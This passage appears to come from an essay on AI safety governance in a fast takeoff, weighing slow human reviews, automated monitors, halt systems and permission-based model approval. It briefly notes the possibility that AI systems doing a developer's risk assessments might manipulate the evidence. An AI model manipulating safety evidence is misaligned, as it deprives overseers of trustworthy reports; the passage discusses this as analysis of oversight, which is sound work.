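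A fast takeoff would move too fast for any safeguard that relies on people reading, negotiating or passing laws after it begins. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. That is reasonable for careful work by a small team, but the next model was nearly ready by then, as Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2 is dated four days later. New treaties and laws would probably take even longer. Halt systems, sealed networks and tested backups could still help if developers had installed them before the takeoff began.

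Automated monitors could keep up with faster AI, but developers would then have to trust the monitors. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once AI has automated AI research, AI systems may also do much of the work behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Relying on either would again require people to predict how an AI will behave, though a monitor can be simpler and better understood than the AI it monitors.

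A safeguard's default setting also affects whether a takeoff can outpace it. If development continues until someone orders a halt, a slow reviewer falls behind. Requiring permission for each new model would keep people involved however fast AI research became, because development would have to wait for the reviewer. But in a four-month takeoff, a single two-month review would give a rival without such a rule half the takeoff to catch up or pull ahead.
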